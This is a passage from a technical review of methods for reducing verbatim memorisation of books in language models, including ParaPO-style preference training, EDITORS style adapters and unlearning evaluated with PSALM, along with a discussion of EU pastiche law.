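Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SUV*, applied the same loss to 500 named books, most of them under copyright. They moved a window through each book to find passages that Llama 3.1 8B could recite. They asked the model to continue each passage differently, in another genre, and used that continuation as the preferred text.

On its own, this training reduced accuracy on a broad test of knowledge from 65.4 to 54.9 per cent. Xu and colleagues limited the damage in two ways. The first compares the direction in which the DPO loss would move the weights, *g*, with the direction that would preserve performance on ordinary tasks, *h*. If the two conflict, so that their product g·h is negative, the method replaces *g* with

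g′ = g − (g·h/‖h‖²)h.

For example, if *h* is (1, 0) and *g* is (−3, 4), the product is −3 and *g′* is (0, 4). *g′* keeps all of *g* except the part that would have undone ordinary skills. The second safeguard penalises changes to the weights, but less heavily for weights that matter more to the memorised passages than to ordinary tasks.

With both safeguards, the most protective version scored 64.6 per cent on the knowledge test. The number of passages that the model continued with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 fell from 1,264 to 23. But the highest score was still 0.86, so the model still reproduced at least one passage almost intact.

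This training can leave a model's knowledge of a book's content in place. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, which introduce the Dursleys, the original model recited the next lines. The retrained model called them "perfectly normal, boring people" and joked about the money they had made from the wizarding world. The wording is mostly new and the tone is still comic, but the model brought in wizards, which the prompt doesn't mention. Using another genre for the preferred text also poses a risk for a user who wants a new story in the author's manner, because it rewards the model for departing from that manner.

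The preferred response can also be a refusal. *CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) first made Llama 3.1 8B memorise five public-domain novels by fine-tuning it on them 20 times over, then trained it with DPO on 800 pairs of responses. In half of the pairs, the preferred response was a refusal and the rejected one copied a novel. In the other half, the preferred response correctly answered a factual question about the books, so that the model would not refuse those questions too.

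Verbatim copying almost disappeared. The average share of a reference passage that the model reproduced fell from 26.3 to 0.2 per cent. But the share of its answers to factual questions that got stuck in repetition rose from 8 to 58 per cent. The same recipe did less harm to Mistral 7B, where about 10 per cent of answers were repetitive, but it also removed less copying. The average share reproduced fell from 14.1 to 5.5 per cent.

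The training was less effective at stopping the model from retelling a book in new words. An automatic test flagged 10 of 200 answers about the novels' events before training and 11 after. Human annotators, however, judged 32 per cent of a sample of 50 answers risky, down from 48 per cent. They also rated coherence at 2.0 out of 5, down from 3.5, so some answers may have seemed less risky because they made less sense. None of the 50 answers was a refusal, although the training had rewarded refusals to such questions.

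### Penalties during training

Reinforcement learning doesn't need preferred texts. A program can score each output as the model writes it, so a developer could reward a high style score and subtract a penalty for overlap with the author's books. This would discourage both copied pages and neutral prose. Alshehyari and colleagues tried reinforcement learning before DPO, using GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. The reward soon stopped improving, and they abandoned the method. One failed attempt on small models is weak evidence about the general approach, and this one was meant to block copying, with no reward for style.

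A developer can also add a penalty while the model is first learning an author's text. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models with between 1.4 and 70 billion parameters and tracked what they memorised. Memorisation rose sharply in the first few passes through the data, often well before the model performed best on the task. A score based on short runs of words predicted memorisation, so a developer can use it to stop training early with little loss of performance. Adding a penalty related to this score to the training loss reduced memorisation by up to 40 per cent.

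Developers can also try to prevent memorisation during pretraining. *Apertus* (2025) describes two open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that were pretrained with a "Goldfish loss". This leaves selected tokens out of the loss, so the model isn't directly trained to predict them and can't learn a passage as one continuous sequence. The developers planted passages from Project Gutenberg in the training data up to 128 times, and neither model recited them, even after prompts of up to 5,000 tokens. Unlike ParaPO, this approach aims to keep the text out of the weights, but only developers who train a model from scratch can use it.

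### Adversarial prompts and later training

Chen and colleagues did not test ParaPO against adversarial prompts or further fine-tuning, and Alshehyari and colleagues likewise left deliberate extraction to future work. The largest model Chen and colleagues tested had eight billion parameters. Larger models memorise more, so training may have to suppress more in them and may reduce their usefulness more. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that every post-training method that reduced memorisation in OLMo 3 32B, a model of code and text, also reduced its usefulness to some extent.

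Results on other models suggest that later training could undo ParaPO's effect. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on harmless facts with no personal information. The model's verbatim recall of already memorised email addresses rose from 0.155 to 0.370, while its refusal rate stayed about the same. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that fine-tuning can bring back book passages that a model's earlier training had suppressed. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) disputes how that study measured recall, but agrees that fine-tuning can expose memorised text.

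None of these experiments used a model trained with ParaPO, but the switch gives reason to expect a similar result, since the text is still recoverable from the model. A direct test would fine-tune a ParaPO model on harmless material, such as recipes or new fiction, then repeat the book and quotation tests with many samples per prompt.

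## EDITORS: learning an author's voice with content signals suppressed

EDITORS (Editing LoRA Subspaces), Wang and colleagues' method, makes use of the loss of style that was a weakness in ParaPO's paraphrases. It uses paraphrases that keep the content but lose most of the style to help locate the signals that carry content inside a model. The model then learns the author's voice with those signals suppressed.

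The simpler approach is to fine-tune a model directly on the author's books. Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, did this for ten authors with LoRA adapters on Llama 2 7B. A classifier matched 88 per cent of the outputs to the right author, compared with 69 per cent when the model had five excerpts in its prompt instead of an adapter. But the adapters also learned characters from the books. Half of the names the P. G. Wodehouse adapter produced, when given prompts that called for a name, came from its training books.

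Liu and colleagues then left names out of the training loss. The share of names from the training books fell from 50 to 23 per cent for Wodehouse and from 61 to 45 per cent for Jane Austen. However, the classifier also recognised fewer outputs as Austen's, down from 100 to 76 per cent. Leaving out names also doesn't stop the model from reproducing plots or phrases. EDITORS looks for content in the model's internal representations instead of in a list of words.

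### Finding the content directions

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the EDITORS experiments, uses 4,096 numbers per token. These can be treated as the coordinates of an arrow, so a particular combination of them is called a direction. Wang and colleagues assume that a few directions carry most of the variation in content. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) states the stronger assumption that a limited set of directions contains all the information about a concept.

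To find the directions, Wang and colleagues have GPT-4o mini rewrite each training passage as short factual statements in plain prose, with the names unchanged. One statement from a novel by Edward Phillips Oppenheim reads "Forrest said that trouble had already arrived for him." They then train a content adapter to predict these statements. The adapter changes part of the model's attention mechanism, which determines how each token draws on earlier ones.

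Singular value decomposition then splits the adapter's weights into three matrices:

ΔW_c = U Σ Vᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, ordered by how strongly the content adapter responds to them. EDITORS keeps the first *k* as the content directions, V_c, and discards the adapter.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the content adapter turned (x₁, x₂) into (3x₁ + 4x₂, 0). The content direction would be v = (0.6, 0.8), because the adapter stretches inputs along v the most, making them five times longer. It would map inputs along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), to zero.

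### Learning style from what remains

Next, a new style adapter learns from the original passages, each labelled with its author's name. Before an activation *x* reaches one of the adapted parts of the network, the software removes the content directions from it:

x′ = x − V_c V_cᵀ x.

With a single direction v, the reduced activation is x′ = x − (v·x)v. The frozen weights W and the style adapter ΔW_s both receive x′, so the output is (W + ΔW_s)x′.

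In the two-number example, suppose a novelist's sentence about the sea has the activation (2, 1). Then v·x is 2, and x′ is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). A sentence about a bank by the same novelist has the activation (3.8, 3.4), so v·x is 5, and x′ is again (0.8, −0.6). Both sentences give the style adapter the same input, so it can't learn from them to associate the novelist with the sea.

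The projection can also remove style, unless style is perpendicular to content. If terse writing shifts an activation by (1, 0), the projection changes that shift to (0.64, −0.48), reducing its length from 1 to 0.8. If terseness pointed along v, the projection would remove it completely.

The projection stays in place when the model writes, but it is a small intervention. The adapters in the main experiments have rank 8, so each one supplies at most eight of the 4,096 possible directions. The rest of the network still receives full activations, so the model can follow a request for, for example, a story about a bank, but some information about content can also reach the style adapter from other layers.

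The evidence that these directions represent content is indirect. Wang and colleagues asked several versions of the model factual questions about the training passages, and the version with the content adapter answered best in all four model families they tested. This shows that the adapter learned content, but its strongest directions may also reflect the plain, list-like style of GPT-4o mini's statements. If so, the projection also removes some style.

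### Why attribution still needs content

EDITORS can also identify the author of a passage. The table shows its accuracy on articles by 10 and 50 Reuters journalists, posts by 50 bloggers, and passages from books by 30 authors on Project Gutenberg. Plain fine-tuning uses the same Llama model without the projection. STAR is a network trained to represent authorship in social media posts.

| Method | 10 journalists (%) | 50 journalists (%) | 50 bloggers (%) | 30 book authors (%) |
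|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDITORS | 96.3 | 80.4 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.0 | 67.3 | 65.3 | 75.7 |
| STAR | 91.8 | 67.3 | 65.4 | 53.3 |
| StyleDistance | 20.6 | 8.0 | 15.4 | 11.7 |
| Wegmann and colleagues' embedding | 18.2 | 4.3 | 15.6 | 5.0 |

The last two rows show style embeddings whose training was meant to exclude content. Wang and colleagues attribute the embeddings' low scores to the loss of useful information, since an author's subjects are evidence of authorship. Given only the neutral statements, their EDITORS classifier still identified the right journalist out of 50 for 53 per cent of articles and the right book author out of 30 for 27 per cent of passages. Names and subjects probably explain much of this accuracy, although some style may have survived the rewriting.

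Lost content can't fully explain the embeddings' scores, because Wibisono and Wang recovered the topic of short reviews from both almost perfectly. Both are also small networks trained on Reddit posts or single sentences, so long passages of fiction are unlike their training data.

A test that removed one training step gives better evidence that content helps. For attribution, the style adapter normally starts from an adapter already trained on the original passages without any projection. Without this warm-up, accuracy fell to 66.8 per cent for the 50 journalists, 62.1 per cent for the bloggers and 73.3 per cent for the book authors, all slightly below plain fine-tuning. Suppressing content therefore improved attribution only when the model had first trained with the content available.

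The improvement on books was also smaller in other models. Across the seven that Wang and colleagues tried, EDITORS beat ordinary fine-tuning on the book authors by 0.6 to 6.7 percentage points, with the largest gain in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Imitating 30 authors

For imitation, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 400 passages of about 700 words by each of the 30 book authors, or roughly 280,000 words per author, the length of about three novels. They skipped the warm-up and started the style adapter from zero.

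In the first test, each model wrote 900 continuations. For each one, it received an author's name and a five-word opening, usually taken from a different author. Style similarity is the share of continuations that a classifier attributed to the requested author, averaged over six classifiers. Guessing would score 3.3 per cent.

BLEU measures copying here, on a scale from 0 to 100. It compares each output with all of the author's training passages, so a phrase counts as shared if it occurs in any of them. Self-BLEU compares the outputs for one author with each other, and a lower score means more variety. "Direct fine-tuning" is the method of Liu and colleagues.

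| Method | Style similarity (%) | BLEU | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-4 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 27.4 |
| Direct fine-tuning | 53.4 | 40.4 | 37.5 |
| EDITORS | 56.5 | 27.1 | 24.4 |
| EDITORS with warm-up | 59.8 | 47.2 | 34.8 |

EDITORS did better than direct fine-tuning on all three measures. The difference in style is small, but EDITORS scored 1 to 5 points higher on all six classifiers. EDITORS still involves a trade-off, because its warm-up added 3 points of style similarity but also 20 points of BLEU.

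Full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, would probably lead to more copying than any of these methods. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) compared fine-tuned models' outputs with their training text. Full fine-tuning often led to outputs with a similarity above 0.8, while most outputs after LoRA training stayed below 0.6.

### Requests for a particular subject

The second test is closer to what a user would want. Wang and colleagues wrote seven one-sentence summaries, such as "A missing item is found by careful thinking, not force." They asked for each summary in the style of each of the 30 authors, which gave 210 outputs, and repeated the test three times. Two language models rated how well each output matched its summary, and the table shows their average rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. ASTRAPOP trains a model to rewrite text in an author's style by rewarding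 good rewrites.

| Method | Style similarity (%) | Match to summary | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-4 | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| ASTRAPOP | 46.0 | 3.7 | 27.1 |
| Direct fine-tuning | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |
| EDITORS with warm-up | 54.1 | 39.2 | 45.6 |

EDITORS now leads direct fine-tuning by 11 points on style, up from 3 in the first test. This is stronger evidence that it learned style, because every author received the same seven subjects. A classifier that relied on an author's usual subjects should have given a higher score to a model that returned to them.

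The outputs matched the summary only partly. A score of 68.2 corresponds to an average rating of 3.7 out of 5, and the judges were told to accept any clear mention of the idea. A stricter automatic test checked whether the summary follows logically from the output. EDITORS passed 10 per cent of the time, direct fine-tuning 5 per cent and GPT-4 16 per cent.

The reduction in overlap did not extend to blogs. On posts by ten bloggers, EDITORS raised style similarity from 22 to 38 per cent, but BLEU fell only from 36.6 to 35.0, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

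### What lowered the overlap

The warm-up ablation is the most informative result about imitating a style without copying content. Both versions of EDITORS trained for eight passes through the data and used the same projection, but one spent the first four passes learning the original passages without the projection. When the user specified the subject, that version had a BLEU score of 45.6, compared with 27.4 for the other. In this setting, it also followed the summary much less closely and was no better at style.

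A BLEU of 45.6 is almost as high as direct fine-tuning's 47.2, so the later projection had little effect on phrases the adapter had already learned. A developer has to apply EDITORS from the start, because adding it to an existing adapter trained on a novelist's books would probably leave most of the overlap in place.

Wang and colleagues also increased the number of content directions from 4 to 16. This lowered BLEU from 29.4 to 25.1 and raised the match to the summary from 54.7 to 69.5, while style similarity hardly changed. If overlap and style were inseparable, removing more directions should have reduced both.

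But removing just four directions produced most of the difference from direct fine-tuning. The first few directions may carry most of the content that matters, or removing any four strong directions may make it harder for an adapter to memorise phrases. To find out, researchers could remove the same number of directions taken from an adapter trained on unrelated text. If BLEU fell just as far, the neutral statements would not be the reason for the improvement.

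### What the BLEU scores measure

A BLEU between 20 and 30 indicates moderate overlap by the researchers' own rule of thumb, but it is still much higher than GPT-4's 4.4 in the first test. GPT-4's score is a poor target because GPT-4 imitated the authors badly. Its score also varies with the task, rising to 16.5 when the user specified a subject, perhaps because its outputs differed in length and BLEU penalises short texts.

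A better target would be the overlap between passages by the same author, the baseline that Gupta and Ishihara used for Amazon reviewers. Wang and colleagues kept some of each author's books out of training, so they could calculate the BLEU of passages from those books against the training passages. A score of about 27 would mean that EDITORS reuses phrases about as much as the authors do, while a score of 15 would mean that much of its remaining overlap is excessive.

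BLEU is also a poor measure of long copied passages, because it counts matching runs of one to four words. In the second test, ASTRAPOP and EDITORS had almost the same BLEU (27.1 and 27.4), but the longest exact match with the training text was 1,934 characters for ASTRAPOP and 44 for EDITORS. For direct fine-tuning it was 51 characters, or about nine words.

Neither EDITORS nor direct fine-tuning reproduced anything close to a page in this test, and the improvement from one to the other is in short phrases. The test gave them little occasion to copy more, because its subjects were generic and the prompt told the model not to copy the source text. Even without those limits, finding no long copies in 630 outputs would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.5 per cent. A more demanding test would give the model the opening paragraph of a training passage, or a summary of a scene from one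 of the books, and sample many continuations.

Measuring overlap in wording also misses borrowed subjects. In one example from the first test, EDITORS continued an opening by H. G. Wells, "The third time I got", in the style of Jack London, describing a man who writes 5,000 words and works himself to exhaustion. The longest copied run was six words, but London's novel *Martin Eden* is also about an exhausted, struggling writer. All the classifiers attributed the passage to London, possibly in part because of its theme.

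### Judges that share the method

Four of the six style classifiers are EDITORS models trained to recognise the same 30 authors from the same passages, so they might give higher scores to text from a generator that encodes authors in a similar way. The other two, STAR and an older classifier called BertAA, also scored EDITORS above direct fine-tuning in the first test, by 5 and 4 points, so shared design is unlikely to explain the whole result.

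Wang and colleagues also used two other embeddings as judges, StyleDistance and one by Wegmann and colleagues. These matched 23 and 20 per cent of the EDITORS outputs to the right author, compared with 8 and 11 per cent for direct fine-tuning. But in the attribution test, the same embeddings had matched only 12 and 5 per cent of the authors' genuine passages. An embedding that matches imitations more often than originals may be responding to exaggerated habits in the imitations, so these scores add only modest support.

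Wang and colleagues acknowledge the lack of human readers as a limitation. Readers who know an author well could judge qualities that a classifier may ignore, such as whether a joke works. They could also say whether an output resembles the author's prose or only mentions the author's usual subjects.

### What the base model already knew

The 30 authors include Oscar Wilde, Rudyard Kipling and Robert Louis Stevenson, whose books are in the public domain and widely copied online. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) note in *Memorization* that earlier Llama models were trained on Project Gutenberg and that Llama 3.1 probably was too. EDITORS may therefore have strengthened styles the model had already learned. The results don't show how well EDITORS would learn an unpublished writer's voice from the same amount of text.

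Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the authors whom an unmodified Llama model had the most trouble identifying. However, a model that can't name a passage's author may still be able to continue the passage word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They found that most models had not memorised most of the books, but that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely. The much smaller model in the EDITORS experiments has probably memorised less.

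EDITORS freezes the base model's weights, so anything the model has memorised stays in them. The projection changes the input to some parts of the network, which might make a passage harder to reproduce, but it isn't designed to erase anything. The EDITORS experiments also didn't test whether fine-tuning on an author brings back memorised text from other books, as it did in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

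The overlap scores would also miss some of this copying because they compare outputs only with the training passages. A paragraph that the model recited from one of an author's other books would add little to BLEU, and the style classifiers would probably count it as a successful imitation. Searching all of each author's books for matches, including those left out of the adapter's training, would catch such copying.

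### The same content by different authors

Wang and colleagues say they could not isolate the effect of style more directly because no suitable dataset has the same real content in different authors' styles. With such a dataset, subject matter would not help a classifier tell authors apart, and researchers could compare an imitation with what the author wrote about the same events.

The prose equivalent of the filters in *UnlearnCanvas* would be a language model that rewrote each passage in 30 styles. But the rewrites would be only as good as the model's ability to imitate styles, which is what the researchers want to test.

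The Bible is a partial exception. *Evaluating prose style transfer with the Bible* (2017) collects 34 English versions, aligned verse by verse. A researcher could train an adapter on one version's Old Testament, give the model plain statements of the events in the New Testament, and compare the verses it writes with that version's own. But language models have probably memorised the best-known versions, and a translator has much less freedom than a novelist to choose what to notice or leave out.

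A small new collection might be more useful. Researchers could commission a dozen writers to write the same 50 scenes from plain outlines, and keep the results offline. An adapter could learn each writer's voice from 40 of the scenes and attempt the other ten. Comparing its attempts with the writer's own versions would test style on fixed content, and searching the 40 training scenes for matching passages would detect copying. Because the base model could not have seen the texts, any long match must have come from the adapter's training.

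## PSALM: unlearning a set of books and testing whether the style goes too

EDITORS adds an author's style to a model but leaves everything the model has memorised in its weights. Unlearning is meant to remove text, such as one publisher's novels. Retraining from scratch without the novels would do this exactly, but it is too expensive for most requests, so researchers look for approximations. An approximation that removed a novelist's text but kept the style would suit a developer who wants imitation without copying. PSALM, a 2026 test built on EU copyright law, measures style as well, which most tests of unlearning don't.

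### Forgetting Harry Potter

In the best-known early attempt, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) at Microsoft tried to make Llama 2 7B forget J. K. Rowling's novels. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by penalising the model for predicting the books correctly. Eldan and Russinovich saw two problems with it. First, most words in a novel can be predicted from a knowledge of English, so penalising "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" mainly damages the model's ability to complete introductions. Second, a model that learns not to name Ron as Harry's best friend will name Hermione instead.

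They decided to train the model on the words that a reader who had never heard of Harry Potter might expect. To find these words, they first trained a copy of the model further on the books and looked at which tokens it now favoured. A language model gives every possible next token a score before it calculates probabilities. If *v* is the original model's score and *v*⁺ is the copy's, the generic score is

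v_generic = v − α max(0, v⁺ − v), with α = 5.

Suppose the text is "His best friends were", and extra training raises the score of "Ron" from 8 to 9 but leaves "Sarah" at 6. The generic score of "Ron" is 8 − 5 = 3, so "Sarah" has the higher generic score.

This didn't work well alone, because the original model often gave "Ron" such a high probability that extra training changed it little. Eldan and Russinovich also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, with generic replacements such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch", and recorded the original model's predictions on the text with those replacements made. They combined the results of both methods and fine-tuned the model to produce these generic predictions when given Rowling's original text.

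The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for the original training. The model's score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell only from 57.7 to 55.7 per cent.

One test prompt asked for a short story in the style of Harry Potter. The original model began a tale about a young wizard, while the retrained model opened with a cliché, "It was a dark and stormy night". Eldan and Russinovich wanted this result because they used the prompt to check for leftover knowledge. But a user who wanted Rowling's style with new characters would not have received it. One opening line is little evidence, but it shows that the test rewarded losing the style as well as the content.

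The forgetting was also less complete than the familiarity score suggests. Eldan and Russinovich found that the model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model answered correctly when asked in Russian who Harry Potter was. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), a reply to the original paper, also found removal harder than Eldan and Russinovich had reported.

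### Negative preference optimisation

PSALM's experiment uses a later method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, derived from the DPO loss that ParaPO uses. NPO drops DPO's preferred text and keeps only the rejected one, a passage *x* from the forget set. With π for the model in training and π₀ for a frozen copy of the original, the loss for one passage is

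L = −(2/β) ln σ(−β ln[π(x)/π₀(x)]) = (2/β) ln(1 + [π(x)/π₀(x)]^β).

Gradient ascent minimises ln π(x), which has no lower limit. However improbable the passage becomes, training can always make it more improbable, and it keeps pushing with undiminished force. The NPO loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of ln π(x) multiplied by a weight,

W = 2π(x)^β / (π(x)^β + π₀(x)^β).

At the start, the two models give the passage the same probability, so W is 1 and NPO's update is as strong as gradient ascent's. With β = 0.1, W falls to 0.24 once the log probability of the passage has dropped by 20 nats, and to about 0.01 after a drop of 50. Passages the model has already unlearned therefore have almost no further effect on its weights.

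Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of training steps, while NPO moves it only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. In language models, gradient ascent soon produced gibberish. They tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies of 200 authors. When a model had to forget 10 per cent of the authors, only NPO with an added term for the retain set produced a model that stayed useful on other questions and whose answers passed a statistical comparison with those of a retrained model.

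The added term improved both forgetting and usefulness, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model writes a fluent sentence with the wrong names. If that also held for novels, some style might survive, but the form preserved here is the ordinary phrasing of a biographical answer, which hundreds of retained examples share.

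*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) then tested unlearning more broadly, with the Harry Potter novels as one of two forget sets. An author might want the model to stop reciting the text, to be unable to answer questions about it, and to give no sign that it was in the training data. A developer also needs the model to stay useful and to handle large and repeated unlearning requests. Of eight methods tested on models with seven billion parameters, most reduced recitation and factual knowledge to some degree, NPO especially, but only one avoided revealing that the books had been in the training data. A model can reveal this by assigning a book a suspiciously low probability. NPO also made the model much less useful and handled large and repeated requests poorly.

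None of the six criteria concerns style. The retain set for the novels consists of articles from a fan wiki, so a method could completely erase Rowling's style without lowering its score. Such tests also don't cover other books, and in the ParaPO experiments, unlearning books did little to reduce copying from outside the forget set.

### How PSALM judges an output

In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, Noah Scharrenberg and Chang Sun try to measure the similarities that a European court might care about. They use PSALM, which compares an output with one source passage through ten evaluators. Six check for similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot structure, sequence of scenes and world-building. The other four check for reasons a similarity might be lawful: parody, pastiche, quotation, and stock elements that any writer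 in the genre would use.

Each evaluator splits its question into five or six smaller ones. For narrative voice, the judge model, GPT-5 nano, compares

- the point of view,
- the narrator's distance from the characters' thoughts,
- how far the narrator intrudes,
- the tense and the narrator's position in time,
- whose perception filters the events, and
- how the narrator addresses the reader.

It grades each of the six on a five-level scale from clearly different to near-identical. A final prompt then gives it the six grades with suggested weights, about 45 per cent for the first two together and about 5 per cent for the last. It then chooses an overall verdict worth 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

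This is easier to inspect than a single similarity score, since a lawyer can see and change any weight they disagree with. Scharrenberg and Sun took the categories from EU case law and literary theory but set the weights by judgement. They acknowledge that courts don't always add up factors this way, because the absence of one necessary element can defeat a claim however strong the others are.

The verdicts also make averages hard to interpret. A mean of 0.3 could come from 100 outputs that all differ somewhat from their sources, or from 30 near-copies and 70 outputs with nothing in common.

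### Learning and unlearning Dutch novelists

Scharrenberg and Sun chose 11 Dutch authors from before 1900, whose work is out of copyright. Language models translated about 500 passages of 200 to 800 tokens each into English and modern Dutch. A model also wrote a request to go with each passage, asking for a scene in the style of the work or author and mentioning characters, places or events from it. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, which has only one billion parameters, to answer each request with the real passage. They trained one version per language, with ten passes through the data.

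Next, they used NPO to make each version forget roughly 130 of the passages, with a term to protect its answers on the other 350 or so. For some authors, the forget set contained all of their books in the collection. For others, it contained only some of their books, and the rest stayed in the retain set.

The table gives the English scores, except that the ranges for the forget set after unlearning cover both languages. The ranges for style and content span the individual evaluators' scores. "Wording" averages exact matches, BLEU and ROUGE-L, all on a scale from 0 to 1, and "content" averages the scores for characters, plot, scenes and world-building.

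| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set: wording | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Forget set: style | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.25–0.35 |
| Forget set: content | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.15–0.35 |
| Retain set: wording | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Retain set: style | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Retain set: content | 0.27 | 0.97 | about 0.80 |

The Dutch model started with a lower style score on the forget set, 0.08, and reached 0.97 after fine-tuning. Exact matches on the forget set fell to zero in both languages. On the retain set, 55 per cent of English outputs still contained the whole source passage word for word. Some outputs for forgotten passages also still had very similar characters or world-building, which can't be seen from the averages.

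### Whether style survived separately

The scores don't support much of what Scharrenberg and Sun say about style. They conclude that models memorise style as something distinct from wording, because unlearning reduced the wording scores more than the others. They also state that the similarity in style persists when textual overlap is negligible.

After fine-tuning, the model was reciting passages, and Scharrenberg and Sun describe the fine-tuned models in their appendix as "near-perfect retrievers". An exact copy of a passage has the same sentence rhythm, narrator and plot as the passage, so its style score has to be 1. The rise from 0.18 to 1.00 therefore doesn't show whether the model learned a style it could use elsewhere. When overlap on the forget set became negligible after unlearning, the style score was about 0.3, which means "somewhat different" on PSALM's scale.

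The retain set looks like stronger evidence, with a style score still above 0.8, but the model also still reproduced much of the text. If the 55 per cent of outputs that were exact copies each scored 1 on every measure, the others averaged about 0.60 on writing style and 0.49 on BLEU. For comparison, the pastiche about the ferryman's umbrellas scored 0.27 on BLEU, so the outputs that weren't exact copies probably included many close copies.

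On the forget set, unlearning removed 79 to 91 per cent of the English model's gain in style and 92 to 94 per cent of its gain in wording, so both stayed above their original levels. The difference in the share removed is small, and a judge's scores for style aren't comparable to BLEU scores for wording.

A residue could also have simpler explanations. The requests named characters and events from the passages, and the judge saw only the source and the output. A model could therefore share characters with the source by following its instructions, without remembering anything. CopyBench avoids this problem by ignoring names that appear in the prompt. The PSALM paper also describes prompting the original model with abstract themes and the later models with prompts that included the training requests, although its appendix refers to comparisons on shared prompts. If the prompts did differ, some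 of the apparent residue came from that difference.

The retain set is another likely source. It contains other books by some of the same authors, and the same few models translated every passage in it. A model trained only on those 350 passages, which is what unlearning is supposed to produce, would pick up some of the same habits. Scharrenberg and Sun compare the unlearned model with the original Llama, which had seen none of the books, and report that it didn't return to that baseline. But their table of equivalence tests compares the unlearned model with the fine-tuned one, and only on the retain set.

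The judge is another weak point. Scharrenberg and Sun validated it on 50 pairs of texts they constructed themselves. The judge scored each pair five times, and 237 of the 250 scores fell within 0.2 of the intended score. All 13 larger errors were on pairs meant to score between the two extremes. No lawyers or literary scholars scored the texts independently. More importantly for imitation, the validation doesn't show whether PSALM would recognise an author's style in a completely new scene, because the pairs intended to score 1 were near-identical texts with changed names or settings.

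A useful follow-up would add a model fine-tuned on the retain set alone, then ask all the models for scenes on subjects that appear in none of the books. It would also report separately two cases that the published averages combine. In the first, all of an author's books are in the forget set, so the retain set has no examples of that author's style. In the second, only one of the author's books is in the forget set, and a successful method should remove that book's text but keep the style it shares with the others. The follow-up would also need a larger model, since one with a billion parameters may have learned to recite 500 passages without learning much about how their authors write.

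### Style and pastiche in EU law

PSALM counts a similar writing style towards infringement, but EU law may not. Scharrenberg and Sun argue that a distinctive way of writing can reflect the free and creative choices that EU copyright protects. The opposing argument is that copyright protects those choices as they appear in a particular work, while a style is a general method that anyone may apply to new material. The EU Court's furniture judgment of December 2025 fits the opposing argument better, because it gives no weight to a shared overall impression. PSALM's style verdict records something close to that impression.

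Even if a style includes protected elements, the pastiche exception may permit its use. PSALM's pastiche evaluator follows Advocate General Emiliou's opinion in *Pelham II*, the case about the Kraftwerk sample, because the Court of Justice of the European Union had not yet ruled. The Court's judgment of April 2026 broadly followed his opinion, according to Jones Day's *Music Sampling and Pastiche* (2026). PSALM's version is narrower in one respect, because it looks for a tribute without mockery, while the Court also accepts humorous or critical engagement with the earlier work. An earlier Advocate General, Cruz Villalón, saw no need to distinguish parody, caricature and pastiche, as IPKat recalls.

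The judgment also does not require the user to have intended a pastiche. It is enough that someone who knows the original can recognise the pastiche. That could help with machine-written text, whose user may have no clear artistic purpose, but the text must still differ noticeably from the original and engage in a recognisable dialogue with it. The Court added that the exception does not cover all creative reuse. Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* reports that many commentators welcomed the ruling as a victory for artists who borrow. Germany's Federal Court of Justice still has to decide the Kraftwerk dispute by applying the new test to the song.

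A recited page would fail this test because it doesn't differ from the original. PSALM's quotation evaluator came closer to accepting one. The scores it gave rose from near zero to between a third and a half after fine-tuning, because it treated recited passages as something like quotations.

### How tests overstate forgetting

The clearest result in PSALM's experiment is that exact matches fell to zero, but the model may still retain the passages. Scharrenberg and Sun used straightforward prompts and a temperature of 0.1, at which a model nearly always chooses its most likely next token. They did no adversarial testing, so a different prompt might bring the material back, as with erased painters' styles.

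A model's own rewording can hide what it remembers. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) examined answers from Llama 3.2 1B, the same size of model, after it had been trained to forget a tenth of TOFU's invented authors. With NPO, some answers still gave the sensitive information in different words, even though the usual scores suggested successful forgetting.

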